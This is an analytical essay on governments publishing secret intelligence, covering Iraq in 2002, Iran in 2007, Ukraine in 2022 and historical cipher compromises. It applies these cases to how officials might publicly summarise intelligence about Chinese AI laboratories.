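Officials gave the Senate committee a reason for each deletion. The official in charge of the white paper had told the drafter to avoid "we" because he did not know whether any agency would put its name to the text. He considered the change purely stylistic and thought the heading "Key Judgments" made clear that everything below it was judgment. Others said they did not describe disagreements between agencies in public because Iraq could have used the rocket theory as a cover story. They had left out the low-confidence judgments partly because the paper covered only the weapons Iraq possessed. One official added that publishing those judgments would have meant "telling Saddam what we think he is thinking".

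The stylistic reason is weak, because a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The worry about a cover story is more serious, but the 2002 white paper disclosed that some analysts thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and omitted only who those analysts were.

The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public". It found no evidence that administration officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons.

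But restoring every caveat would not have made the summary right. The committee found that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports (Kerr 2004, *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*). Even the secret key judgments included "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" without "we judge" in front of it, and two CIA analysts told investigators that the statement should have been qualified. A State Department analyst regretted that the key judgments did not better match the longer text, because many readers go no further. Doubt was therefore lost twice, first between the full estimate and its key judgments, and again between the key judgments and the white paper.

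Analysts had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, so publishing the confidence levels could even have made this central error more persuasive. The missing caveats would have helped readers most on the nuclear programme and on whether Saddam was likely to attack.

In June 2008 the committee finished comparing officials' prewar statements with the intelligence available to them. It concentrated on five major speeches and approved the report by ten votes to five, according to Crail, in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. The committee found that many general claims about Iraq's weapons matched the intelligence, although officials had often expressed more certainty than the analysts. The intelligence contradicted one claim, that Saddam was prepared to give such weapons to terrorists. The white paper had left out the estimate's judgments on that subject.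 Tenet declassified some of them on 7 October 2002 in a letter to Senator Bob Graham, then the committee's chairman, and newspapers printed the letter that week.

Rockefeller (2008) argued in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, a speech he gave as the committee's chairman, that secrecy law had made the debate one-sided. Officials could declassify whatever helped their case, while anyone who disclosed the rest risked prosecution. Four Republican members of the committee objected that the majority had refused to examine similar statements by the Clinton administration and had not let the accused officials respond. Their complaints about the inquiry are fair but don't address Rockefeller's point about who controls declassification. The Iraq claims still made some allies doubt American warnings in 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine.

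### Iran's halted programme

The agencies tightened their procedures after Iraq. Collectors now had to formally assess the sources behind each estimate, and every National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) explained terms such as "probably" and "high confidence". In *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a case study sponsored by the CIA, Treverton (2013) reports that the Iran estimate of November 2007 ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. A June draft had repeated the agencies' 2005 judgment that Iran sought nuclear weapons. New intelligence then arrived, and analysts spent months checking it, partly because they feared that Iran had planted it.

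The published summary of the 2007 estimate concluded with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". The same sentence added, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least "keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons". A footnote defined the programme as weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding "Iran's declared civil work related to uranium conversion and enrichment".

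That exclusion mattered because the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions over the declared work. Enrichment raises the proportion of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Modestly enriched uranium can fuel a reactor, and enriching it much further makes it usable in a bomb. Producing enough of this material is the slow part of building a bomb, because designing the weapon is a well-understood engineering task.

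Further down in the key judgments, the agencies reported that civilian enrichment was continuing. Analysts thought Iran could probably make enough material for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, though the State Department's bureau considered this unlikely before 2013. In 2005 the agencies had thought an Iranian weapon unlikely before the early or mid-2010s, so the expected date had hardly changed. But, as Treverton points out, the agencies never explained in the key judgments that the supply of material determined how soon Iran could build a weapon.

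Analysts put the halt first because it was the biggest change from 2005, and their rules required them to highlight changed judgments. They were also writing for officials who knew the subject. When the agency heads met on 27 November to approve the estimate, they began by deciding not to publish any of it.

### Why the White House published it anyway

President Bush decided within days to release the key judgments, and the public saw them on 3 December. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, thought publication was right because the United States had used its earlier assessments to persuade other countries to act against Iran, and so had some duty to tell them its view had changed. Bush also wanted to "shape the news stories with the facts" before someone leaked them. Vice President Dick Cheney told a reporter, "Everything leaks." Stephen Hadley, the national security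 adviser, feared that members of Congress would compare the new estimate with the published findings of 2005 and accuse the administration of hiding the difference. The Federation of American Scientists noted that Congress had asked in advance for an unclassified summary.

After Iraq, officials also feared that a public version that differed from the secret one would revive the charge of manipulation, so they made only trivial changes instead of explaining the text better. Hadley called the affair "a Greek tragedy". He said analysts would have written the key judgments very differently if they had written them for the public from the start.

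At the press briefing, Hadley began with Iran's secret programme, but reporters asked why the government had been wrong for two years and why the president had exaggerated the threat. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush later wrote that support for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008), a critique for the Heritage Foundation, also argued that the release had set back American efforts to contain Iran. However, the analysts had attributed the halt mainly to international pressure and had taken it as a sign that pressure could work.

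It is uncertain how much the 2007 release affected sanctions. Bush and Phillips both wanted more pressure on Iran, and neither could show how much support other governments would have given without the release. The Security Council still adopted further sanctions in March 2008.

Treverton defends the estimate itself. Its main conclusion held up, and intelligence chiefs repeated it to Congress until at least early 2012. Unlike the Iraq white paper, the published text named the agencies that disagreed, gave a confidence level for most of its judgments and compared its conclusions with those of 2005. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) suggested that an official summary might also protect the agencies from misleading leaks. Treverton thinks that without one, the opening clause would almost certainly have leaked, and officials would have struggled to explain it while the rest was secret.

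Critics replied that the agencies had misjudged what mattered. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, asked why the halt was in the first sentence if it was not the most important point. Henry Kissinger questioned the explanation for the halt, because the halt came in the year the United States invaded Iraq and Iran's leaders may have feared they would be next. The release contained none of the underlying evidence, so readers could not determine the reason for the halt themselves.

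The Iran summary also differs from the cases that the theory of withheld evidence describes. It gave the relevant facts about enrichment in the footnote and on the next page, so nobody had to infer what the government was hiding. The order and emphasis of those facts misled readers.

### Publication and analysts' candour

After the Iran affair, Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, still believed that analysts write less boldly if they expect publication. His deputy David Shedd had given the same reason for secrecy, according to Dawn's *US intelligence discontinues publication of reports*. McConnell learned from the affair to avoid unclassified key judgments if possible, and to write every set with its full context in case someone published it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Reports & Publications* lists no further NIE between December 2007 and July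 2008, after at least three releases in 2007.

Treverton disagrees with the first lesson. Congress increasingly requests NIEs, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) also observed, and there are precedents for publishing them. Treverton therefore advises analysts to assume that their key judgments will become public, and to add context without softening bad news.

The two estimates only partly support McConnell's argument. The Iran analysts wrote boldly and expected secrecy, but that expectation also led them to leave out the explanation that outsiders needed. Secrecy did not make the Iraq estimate accurate or suitably cautious. Neither case shows how analysts would have written if they had planned for publication, and the officials who warn of timidity rely on their experience, not on a comparison of estimates written under each rule. Promising analysts secrecy and then publishing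 their text is probably the worst arrangement, because readers get blunt conclusions without the background and the next promise is harder to believe.

### A one-page summary on a rival's AI

Both faults could easily occur in a public summary about AI. Suppose a secret estimate contains these sentences: "Laboratory A's unreleased model is probably as good at writing software as the best American models. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source. The government's model testers believe the laboratory trained the model on the test questions."

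An official preparing the public version might cut the second sentence to protect the source, and the third because it would reveal to the laboratory which of its results the US government doubts. An editor could then delete "probably" to make the text crisper. The public would read that Laboratory A's model equals the best American ones, and officials could give a reason for each deletion, as they did over Iraq.

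The agencies' current rules on sanitised texts would forbid removing "probably" and the confidence level, though they are less strict about dissents. A congressional aide with clearance could also find all three deletions in a few minutes by comparing the two versions.

The same aide would find nothing wrong with a summary that repeated an estimate's opening words exactly: "We judge with high confidence that China has halted its national programme to build artificial general intelligence." But a footnote might define the programme as a single project under military control, excluding commercial laboratories that were still training larger models. Many people would conclude that China had dropped out of the race. A headline could also overstate China's progress. "A Chinese model has overtaken every American model" might be true of released models on one kind of test, while American laboratories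 had much stronger unreleased models.

Treverton suggests opening such a text with a prominent warning about what it does not cover. Hadley proposed a pie chart of everything policymakers want to know, with each slice sized by importance and marked to show what the agencies do and don't know. For Iran, the enrichment slice would have been larger than the one for weapon design. Officials could still slant a chart about Chinese AI by choosing the sizes, but a large, mostly blank slice for unreleased models would make it harder for them to present a finding about released models as the whole picture.

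## Russia's invasion of Ukraine: disclosure in advance

The Iraq white paper was still hurting American credibility in late 2021, when the American and British governments began to publish intelligence about Russia's coming invasion of Ukraine. Over twelve weeks they released Russian troop numbers and accused Moscow of several plots. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, as the two governments had predicted, but some of their smaller claims remain unproven.

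### The decision to publish

American agencies noticed Russian forces massing near Ukraine in April 2021. In mid-October, President Biden's advisers briefed him using intercepted messages, agents' reports and satellite pictures. According to Jones, they told him that Russia planned to attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground favours tanks. Two forces from the north would seize Kyiv within days, and Russian military intelligence would kill or remove President Volodymyr Zelensky. Some officials in the administration still thought Russia was only trying to intimidate Ukraine.

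Biden tried private warnings first. At the G20 summit in Rome at the end of October, he told the British, French, German and Italian leaders what the intelligence showed, and all but the British prime minister found an invasion implausible. In early November the CIA director, William Burns, went to Moscow to tell Putin what the United States had seen and the consequences he would face if he invaded. Burns left believing that Putin had already decided to attack. But in December the White House was still saying that Putin had not decided, according to *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024).

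*Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) explains that an earlier failure strongly influenced the decision to go public. In 2014 senior intelligence officials had stopped the Obama administration from telling the public, or even NATO, what it knew about the unmarked Russian soldiers in Crimea. Several of Biden's advisers had served in that administration. They expected Russia to invent a pretext for invading and thought fewer people would believe it if the United States exposed it beforehand. This tactic became known as "prebuttal".

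Staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, picked out secret information that might spoil Russia's plans or propaganda. They sent it to the intelligence agencies, whose specialists decided what could go to allies and what to the public, and withheld anything about how they had obtained it. The process could be very fast. On the evening of 22 February, while Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, was still at the State Department, senior officials learned that the invasion was about to start. One of them got a sanitised version of the intelligence cleared and took it to Kuleba within 15 minutes.

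The administration also drew up eight principles for such releases, which Jones lists. A release had to serve a defined policy aim, fit with other measures, give priority to work with allies, be convincing, be easy to understand, justify the risk to sources and go through the agencies' usual channels. It also had to contain something that open sources did not. This last requirement makes it harder for a release to be convincing, because readers can't check information that exists only in secret files.

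Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's main intelligence assessments, judged in late 2021 that an invasion was "highly likely". Officials then began to vet intelligence for release. They were strict because they remembered Iraq, but one insider said highly classified material could be on his desk one day and public the next. From early February 2022, a new Government Information Cell managed the releases and published messages in languages including Russian, Ukrainian, Arabic and Mandarin.

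### What officials showed and what they asserted

The first big disclosure was an authorised leak. On 3 December 2021 the Washington Post published a declassified document that unnamed officials had given it, with a map and satellite photographs. About 70,000 Russian troops were already near Ukraine. The officials said Russia was planning an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops, including 100 battalion tactical groups, units of several hundred soldiers with their own tanks and artillery.

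The photographs were good evidence of the troops already in place, and anyone could compare them with pictures from commercial satellite companies. But the photographs could not show that Russia meant to more than double the force and then use it, so readers had to take that claim on trust.

Later releases contained more accusations and less evidence.

| Date | Claim | What officials published in support | What happened |
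|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Russia plans to attack on several fronts with up to 175,000 troops | A map and satellite photographs | Russia attacked on three fronts on 24 February |
| 14 January | Russian operatives are ready to stage an attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine | Nothing | Russia blamed Ukraine for a car bombing and other incidents in February, but nothing public links them to these operatives |
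| 20 January | Russian spies are recruiting Ukrainian officials to take over the government | Four names, two of them members of parliament | Russia never took Kyiv |
| Late January | Britain says Russia intends to install a puppet government | No documents or recordings | Russia never took Kyiv |
| 3 February | Russia plans a fake video of a Ukrainian atrocity, with corpses and actors playing mourners | Nothing | No such video appeared |
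| 16 February | Russia has added perhaps 7,000 troops while claiming to withdraw | Officials' word | The troops stayed and attacked |

Dylan and Maguire call most of these releases "intelligence-led communications", meaning statements that rest on a secret assessment but don't include it. The British claim about a puppet government is an example. Burns had privately given Zelensky much the same warning on 12 January, but Britain and the United States had been collecting and analysing intelligence on Russia together since mid-2021, so their agreement may have reflected the same reports instead of independent confirmation. Russia's advance on Kyiv fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because Russia could have advanced before choosing who would govern Ukraine.

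Officials also gave dates for the invasion, and the early ones were wrong. They thought it likely on 20 January, and Biden later told allies it could come on 16 February. Gustafson and colleagues defend the analysts by arguing that troops already in position may get their orders only hours before they attack. Since nobody could have known the day weeks ahead, officials had good reason not to name one. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, later said that the British and Americans had got the timing right after getting it wrong before.

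### Deterring Russia

Officials said openly that they hoped to prevent the war. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, told Parliament on 25 January that declassifying the intelligence on the puppet government was meant to help achieve "credible deterrence". The disclosures did not prevent the invasion.

Jones thinks it unfair to blame the disclosures for failing to prevent the invasion. Biden had ruled out sending American troops, and Putin expected a quick victory and believed Russia could survive sanctions. Nilsson also thinks disclosure alone is unlikely to deter a committed adversary. Gustafson and colleagues argue that governments should never treat publication as part of a strategy to deter an attack. Dylan and Maguire suggest that officials may have changed their main aim as the crisis grew, from stopping the invasion to making sure Russia got the blame.

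A weaker claim is that the disclosures bought time. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, was convinced that they had delayed the invasion. But US officials told reporters that China had asked Russia to wait until the Winter Olympics in Beijing were over. The Games ended on 20 February and the invasion began four days later. The timing fits either explanation, and it would also fit if the Russian army wasn't ready earlier. Jones also cites intercepts in which Russian officers worried that the Americans knew their plans. The intercepts come from the US government, whose policy they support, and even if they are accurate, the officers' worry may not have delayed the invasion.

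Publishing the intelligence could also have made war more likely. Dylan and Maguire ask whether Putin could still have backed down without losing face once the world knew his plans. They give no answer, and finding one would probably require Russian records.

### Persuading allies

In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members in Brussels. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors agreed with her assessment. French and German officials doubted that Russia had enough troops to occupy Ukraine, and others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff. When Haines met the heads of NATO countries' intelligence services, some dismissed the idea of an invasion outright. The allies asked for more proof and got some, but the Americans held back much of the raw intelligence for fear of leaks.

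French military intelligence saw the Russian build-up clearly, but its analysts concluded that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Putin had better options. They were right about the cost. By August 2023, American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. According to Gustafson and colleagues, the analysts wrongly assumed that Putin would weigh the cost as they did. On the evening before the attack, intelligence from allies persuaded the French service that Russia would invade. Its chief, General Eric Vidaud, soon lost his job. Kahl reportedly told Burns that the invasion was not going to happen. Kahl was in Ukraine for talks when it began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

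Neither private briefings nor public releases persuaded these services in time. But after a month of briefings, the allies agreed to start planning for an invasion, though they still disagreed about whether one was coming. That compromise, reached in secret meetings, was probably the most useful result of the effort.

The separate effect of publication is harder to find. Dylan and Maguire think that public disclosures pressured hesitant governments through their parliaments and newspapers. In December the new German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, seemed intent on a "new start" with Moscow. By mid-February he was warning Russia of "serious consequences", but he still would not publicly threaten to cancel Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia, or agree to send Ukraine weapons. He halted the pipeline only after Russia recognised two breakaway Ukrainian regions, and agreed to send weapons only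 after the invasion. Russia's actions evidently moved him further than the disclosures did.

Harrington (2022) wrote in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, a week into the war, that nobody could yet know whether the disclosures had been critical in uniting the West. Too much else had happened at the same time, and that is still the main difficulty in judging their effect.

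### Blunting the pretexts

The prebuttals were arguably more successful. Russia did accuse Ukraine of provocations in February, including the car bombing and a supposed plan to stage a radioactive incident. Few Western governments or journalists took the accusations seriously, and Scholz called the claim that Ukraine was committing genocide "ridiculous". The American and British warnings had prepared people to expect such stories.

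Independent investigators deserve much of the credit, though. Groups such as Bellingcat, which work from social media posts, satellite pictures and other public material, quickly exposed the Russian forgeries. Dylan and Maguire think that official warnings may have made investigators more alert, but that investigators needed little government intelligence once they started checking. A forgery is also much easier to expose once it has been released and people can examine it.

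This success may have been limited to audiences that already distrusted Russia. Chaudoin and Lim found that an American accusation against Russia could backfire in countries not firmly aligned with the West. Their experiment took place in 2024 and concerned war crimes, so it can't show how people there reacted to the prebuttals. But it is a reason not to judge the campaign only by its reception in Western countries.

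### Preparing Ukraine

Zelensky doubted the warnings and disliked the publicity. In early November Blinken told him privately about strong signs of a large-scale invasion, but Zelensky found the information too vague. Kuleba asked American officials for details later that month and got none. In January Zelensky told Biden to "calm down the messaging" because talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets. Gustafson and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost Ukraine's economy over $15 billion. Zelensky later explained that if chaos had made people flee before the invasion, Russia would have "devoured" those who remained. He also feared that a full mobilisation would let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a fight.

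Zelensky's generals were more willing than he was to believe the Americans. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said publicly in November that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February. The commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise sooner but met political resistance.

The most useful warnings were specific and secret. In January, Burns visited Kyiv and told Zelensky that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport, north-west of the city, and fly in troops. Even so, Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the east and considered the Russian force north of Kyiv a diversion. When Russia invaded, its troops outnumbered the Ukrainians north of Kyiv by twelve to one and surprised the defenders at Hostomel. The Ukrainians repelled the airborne assault, and Jones partly credits American intelligence.

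The early warning also strengthened the case in London and Washington for sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles and other weapons. The officials who made that case could read the secret reports, so they could have made it without publication. The public campaign clearly hurt Ukraine's economy, while its benefits to Ukraine are hard to separate from those of the private warnings.

### Transparency without evidence

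On 3 February, State Department spokesman Ned Price told reporters about the planned fake video. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked him for the declassified information, Price replied, "I just delivered it." Lee said that Price had only made a series of allegations. Price answered that the government declassified information only when it was confident in it, and suggested that doubters could take comfort in what the Russians were saying.

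The critique in Just Security calls this "faux transparency". Officials showed pictures of troops, which people could already see, but no evidence for their claims about staged pretexts. Price's answer left reporters to choose between trusting Washington blindly and siding with Moscow. The critique cites "Operation Horseshoe" as a precedent. The German government publicised this alleged Serbian plan for ethnic cleansing in Kosovo in 1999 to help justify NATO's air war, and researchers later largely debunked it. On this view, unsupported claims also help Putin because he can dismiss them as hysteria.

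Defenders can reply that Russia did invade, much as the United States and Britain had said it would. Gustafson and colleagues consider the episode a success that partly restored the reputation of American and British intelligence after Iraq. They also recognise that the prebuttals worked because the forecasts came true.

The invasion is good evidence for the main warning but much weaker evidence for the other claims. Suppose a reader in early February thought the agencies were equally likely to have good or poor access to Russian plans, and gave the video claim a 90 per cent chance of being true if access was good and 40 per cent if it was poor, or 65 per cent overall. If good access would have produced a correct invasion warning 90 per cent of the time and poor access 50 per cent, the invasion raises the chance that access was good to 64 per cent. The reader's confidence in the video claim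 should then rise only from 65 to 72 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a correct main prediction always gives only limited support to the details that came with it.

The absence of a video doesn't settle the matter either. Russia may have dropped the plan because the Americans exposed it, or there may never have been a plan. Harrington asks who bears the burden of proof in such a case. If a government can declare success whether or not a video appears, nobody can refute its claim.

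Gustafson and colleagues report that officials later published some assessments held with only medium or low confidence, and quote one official as saying, "It doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it." The official thought it more important to get ahead of Putin. The remark is hard to reconcile with Price's assurance, although it does not imply that the warnings before the invasion were poorly supported. It also undermines the argument that a good record justifies trust in the next release, because the officials had lowered their standard after building that record.

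Just Security recommends that officials support their claims with open-source evidence wherever they can, which would expose no secret sources. That would have been easy for the troop movements but would not have helped with the video, because the only evidence for it was secret.

### How far the case applies to AI

Readers can find out much sooner whether a warning was right in the case of Ukraine than in the case of Chinese AI, and this is the biggest difference between the two for supporters of publishing AI intelligence who might cite Ukraine as proof that early disclosure works. Russia invaded 83 days after the Washington Post published the troop estimate, and people would also have seen if it had sent its soldiers home. Readers could wait indefinitely to check a claim that a Chinese laboratory has an unreleased model as good as the best American one. The laboratory may never release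 the model, or it may release a different one a year later, whose scores would reveal little about what the laboratory had when the claim appeared.

The American warnings about Ukraine were also mainly about a plan, which the agencies had learned by penetrating Russia's political and military leadership. They were much worse at predicting how well the two armies would fight. American analysts thought that Kyiv could easily fall, and a senior Ukrainian official recalls hearing that Russia would conquer his country in four to five days. Officials expected a short war, so they told journalists to expect between 3,000 and 10,000 Russian military deaths. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, later admitted that he had misjudged Ukraine's will to fight.

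This error is the more relevant one for AI. Gustafson and colleagues point out that analysts are good at counting tanks and aircraft, but that the quality of training, morale and command becomes clear only in battle. Similarly, data centres are easier to count than the models trained in them are to judge. The war showed within weeks that estimates of the Russian army were wrong. Public tests can correct estimates of a model that anyone can download, but no comparable event reveals how good a model is while it stays inside a laboratory.

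Harrington's analysis suggests that the two cases also differ in what the public doesn't already know. Before the invasion, the public could see Russia's capabilities in great detail but knew little about Putin's intentions, and the disclosures helped to fill that gap. With AI, outsiders often know more about intentions, because companies and governments announce that they want to build more powerful systems, than about what unreleased models can do. Intelligence disclosures would have to fill that gap with technical claims, which commercial satellites and amateur investigators could do little to confirm. A disclosure about an unreleased model would therefore be more like the claim about the fake video than the claim about the troops.

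A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. Dylan and Maguire recall that in 1961 Britain sent troops to Kuwait because it expected an Iraqi attack, which never came. Nobody could be sure whether the troops had prevented the attack or the intelligence had been wrong. If American officials warned that a Chinese laboratory would take the lead within six months, American laboratories might speed up and stay ahead. The officials could then say the warning had worked, while their critics could say it had been false and had started a needless race.

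Officials could avoid some of these problems by publishing claims that outsiders can later test. They might predict, for example, that a named laboratory will release a model by June that reaches a certain score on a public benchmark. Readers could check that as easily as they checked the prediction of an invasion, although the laboratory could delay the release to embarrass the Americans. Such predictions would also cover only models that a laboratory planned to release, and secret intelligence is most useful for learning about the models it doesn't.

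The NATO compromise is easier to copy. The allies who doubted the warning agreed to plan for an invasion because they would lose little by planning if no invasion came. A government that doubts a claim about Chinese AI can likewise fix weaknesses in its software or better protect its laboratories against theft, since both are worth doing even if the claim is false. The same reasoning would not justify a crash programme to build more powerful AI, because such a programme could be dangerous if the claim was false.

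## What collectors lose when intelligence is published

The officials who published Russia's plans put at risk the sources that had revealed them. Jones argues that each release identifies a target and so shows the adversary where to tighten security, which hinders current and future collection. Burns, the CIA director, defended the Ukraine releases but wanted them to remain the exception, because he thought recklessness was the surest way to lose access to good intelligence.

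### Telegrams read out in Parliament

On 12 May 1927, British police raided the London headquarters of the Soviet trade delegation and of ARCOS, a Soviet trading company. They found incriminating papers, but not the missing military document they were looking for. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, wanted proof against the Soviet government itself before he broke off relations, so on 24 May he read decrypted Soviet telegrams to the House of Commons.

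One of the telegrams, printed in the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1927), showed that a Soviet adviser in China took his orders from Moscow, which Soviet diplomats had denied. Baldwin did not explain how the government had got the telegrams, but he gave their dates, senders and recipients. He also remarked that a word was missing from one, which hinted that someone had decoded the message rather than stolen a copy. Officials in Moscow could look up the originals and work out which ciphers the British were reading. A doubtful audience also tends to ask for details that expose a source. David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, then asked Baldwin to print the documents in full, with the headings that showed where they came from, and Baldwin agreed.

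In another of the telegrams, sent in April, the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London had suggested it would be safer to stop posting certain papers to Moscow for a while. He still trusted his cipher, until Baldwin's speech revealed that the British could read it.

According to the University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927*, the publication backfired because the Soviets switched to a method of encryption that the British could not break. Tiltman, who worked in India on Soviet messages to and from Kabul and Tashkent, describes the change in *Experiences 1920-1939*. Between late 1924 and the summer of 1928, his small section reconstructed four or five Soviet code books. In 1928 the Soviets introduced one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that a clerk adds to a coded message. If nobody reuses a sheet, the message contains no pattern for a codebreaker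 to find. Soviet clerks were allowed to use each pad twice, but Tiltman's section could still read almost nothing.

On those routes the loss lasted at least until Tiltman left India at the end of 1929. It is harder to say how long it lasted elsewhere, partly because the British codebreakers' archive opened to historians only in the 1990s (McKay, 1997, *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941*). Tiltman does not blame Baldwin's speech for the new pads. The Soviets had already changed their ciphers several times since 1920, and Tiltman's section went on reading their messages for about a year after the speech. Baldwin probably hastened a change that the Soviets might have made anyway.

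### What the German files showed

German files that the Allies captured in the Second World War contain evidence of a similar loss. *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), a US National Security Agency study that the agency declassified in 2012, uses them to trace how Germany reacted to the exposure of its old messages. Room 40 was the British navy's codebreaking office in the First World War. In 1925 Admiral Reginald Hall, the retired head of naval intelligence, let an American lawyer, Amos Peaslee, copy 264 decrypted German messages. Peaslee was seeking damages from Germany for wartime sabotage in the United States, and he began filing the messages as evidence on 14 March 1927.

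Two weeks later the German army held a hurried meeting with the maker of its Enigma cipher machine. They agreed to add variable wiring, later a plugboard, which made the machine much harder to break. The foreign ministry began ordering more equipment for printing one-time pads in May. The British government probably never authorised Hall's disclosure, so this was closer to a leak than to strategic declassification. But the Germans learned just as much from it.

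German officials also hinted that they would call the messages forgeries. Hall offered to have British codebreakers repeat the work in front of Peaslee. The Germans dropped the objection, but they now had proof that the British had broken their codes. A Chinese laboratory could use the same trick by denying an accurate American claim and waiting for Washington to publish more evidence.

The NSA study treats the new German security measures as direct results of the disclosure, but some of them began earlier. Enigma's maker had applied for a patent on variable wiring in August 1926, and German diplomats had used one-time pads since the end of the war. The foreign ministry spent over 200,000 Reichsmarks on cipher security between 1927 and 1933, but about two-thirds of that went on a single unexplained purchase in 1931. The timing of the army's meeting still seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

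### Photographs instead of a spy

In October 1962, President Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba using the source he could expose with the least harm. The government published photographs from a U-2 spy plane but said nothing about Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the United States and Britain. The U-2 had taken 928 pictures in a six-minute flight over the island on 14 October, and analysts recognised the missiles partly with the help of manuals from Penkovsky, as Duns recounts in *The Slow Drip Of History*. Many American evaluations of the missile threat drew on his material, which the CIA labelled IRONBARK. That codeword appears on the CIA's *Supplement 7 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), which analysts finished on 27 October.

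The Soviets already knew about the U-2 and what it could do, as Harrington points out, so they learned little about American methods from the pictures. One hint about Penkovsky could have got him killed. The Soviet authorities caught him anyway and shot him in 1963, according to *Lt. Col. Oleg Penkovsky*, the CIA's introduction to its files on him.

Officials also removed details from the photographs. Kent describes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972) how he and other CIA officers took the photographs to allied leaders. British prime minister Harold Macmillan glanced at them for a few seconds. French president Charles de Gaulle said he did not need to see them, because Kennedy would not have sent such an eminent envoy with false information.

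On 23 October 1962, almost every British newspaper doubted the American claim that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. That afternoon Chester Cooper of the CIA showed the pictures to reporters in London, and he later released copies that did not identify the exact locations. His headquarters had also told him not to reveal how many sites there were. A full count would have helped the Soviets work out whether the Americans had missed any. Cooper felt that the reporters left convinced, although they had seen only part of the evidence.

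### Why the damage is hard to measure

According to the NSA study, the consequences of disclosing decrypted messages are often hard to identify. German radio traffic in 1927 showed no sign of the army's decision, whose effects appeared only years later, when the Allies could not read many important German networks. A rival that stops trusting a cipher has no reason to say so. If an informant stops reporting, the agency may never learn whether the cause was a press release, a transfer or an arrest.

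Agencies that trace a loss to a disclosure rarely publish what they find, since that could expose more about their methods. The known cases therefore come mostly from archives that opened decades later, and they are probably more damaging than average because a harmless release gives historians little to write about. Agencies also have a reason to stress the danger of publishing, and politicians who want to publish have a reason to play it down.

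The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. American agencies were still intercepting worried Russian officers after the first releases, according to Jones, so they kept at least some of their access, perhaps because an army about to invade had no time to replace its communications. Jones also notes that Russia's security services had to spend time hunting for double agents, which would have hindered Russia but also endangered any real agents.

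Publication may make analysts less candid, and it may also lead agencies to hide more from their own government. Harrington warns that agencies that fear careless publication may limit who sees their most sensitive reports. The president would still get them, but the mid-level officials who do most of the policy work might not.

### What a figure about AI would give away

How much collectors would lose if a figure about Chinese AI were published depends mainly on where the figure came from. There is little public evidence of how Chinese laboratories would react, but the way each source works suggests what the laboratories could do.

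China knows that satellites photograph its territory, and anyone can buy commercial pictures of a large data centre, so publishing a satellite image of one reveals little about how the US collects intelligence. A claim that the building holds 60,000 working chips reveals more, because an ordinary photograph could not show that. The owner would wonder whether the Americans had measured the building's heat, seen the electricity bills or recruited an engineer. The owner could then spread the chips over several smaller sites, install them in old factories or rent computing capacity abroad. But that many chips need a lot of power and cooling, which are hard to hide completely.

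**Trade and customs records.** National totals are often public and expose nobody. But if an intelligence agency stated that a named company shipped 3,000 banned chips to China in March, smugglers would learn which paperwork it had read. They could set up a new company or choose another route within weeks. Governments could also stop publishing detailed customs data, which would deprive independent researchers of it too.

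**Intercepted messages** carry the same risk as Baldwin's telegrams. Suppose an engineer tells a colleague in a private chat that an unreleased model scored 71.4 per cent on a programming test. If Washington publishes that number, the laboratory can search its messages for it and change how its staff communicate the next day. Publishing "about 70 per cent" is only slightly safer if few people knew of any result. A suspicious laboratory could also give each team a slightly different score and see which one appears in an American report.

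**People inside laboratories.** Facts that seem harmless separately can together expose an informant. Suppose 40 employees know the size of a new model and 25 know when its training will end, but only five know both. A report that gives the size leaves 40 suspects, and a second that gives the date leaves five. An agency that published regularly would therefore have to check each new detail against everything it had already published. The laboratory could respond by letting fewer people see results, monitoring phones and restricting travel. Those measures might slow its research, which some American officials would welcome, but they would endanger the informant and could discourage others from coming forward.

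**Purchases and tests of released models.** Publishing a score for an open-weight model exposes almost no secret, and the company cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. If users can reach the model only through a paid service, a published test could help the company find the testers' questions in its logs. It could then block their accounts or train its next model on similar questions. The company could also stop releasing its models' parameters. It would lose users and influence by doing so, so a single bad score probably would not persuade it, but repeated scores that led to bans on its products might.

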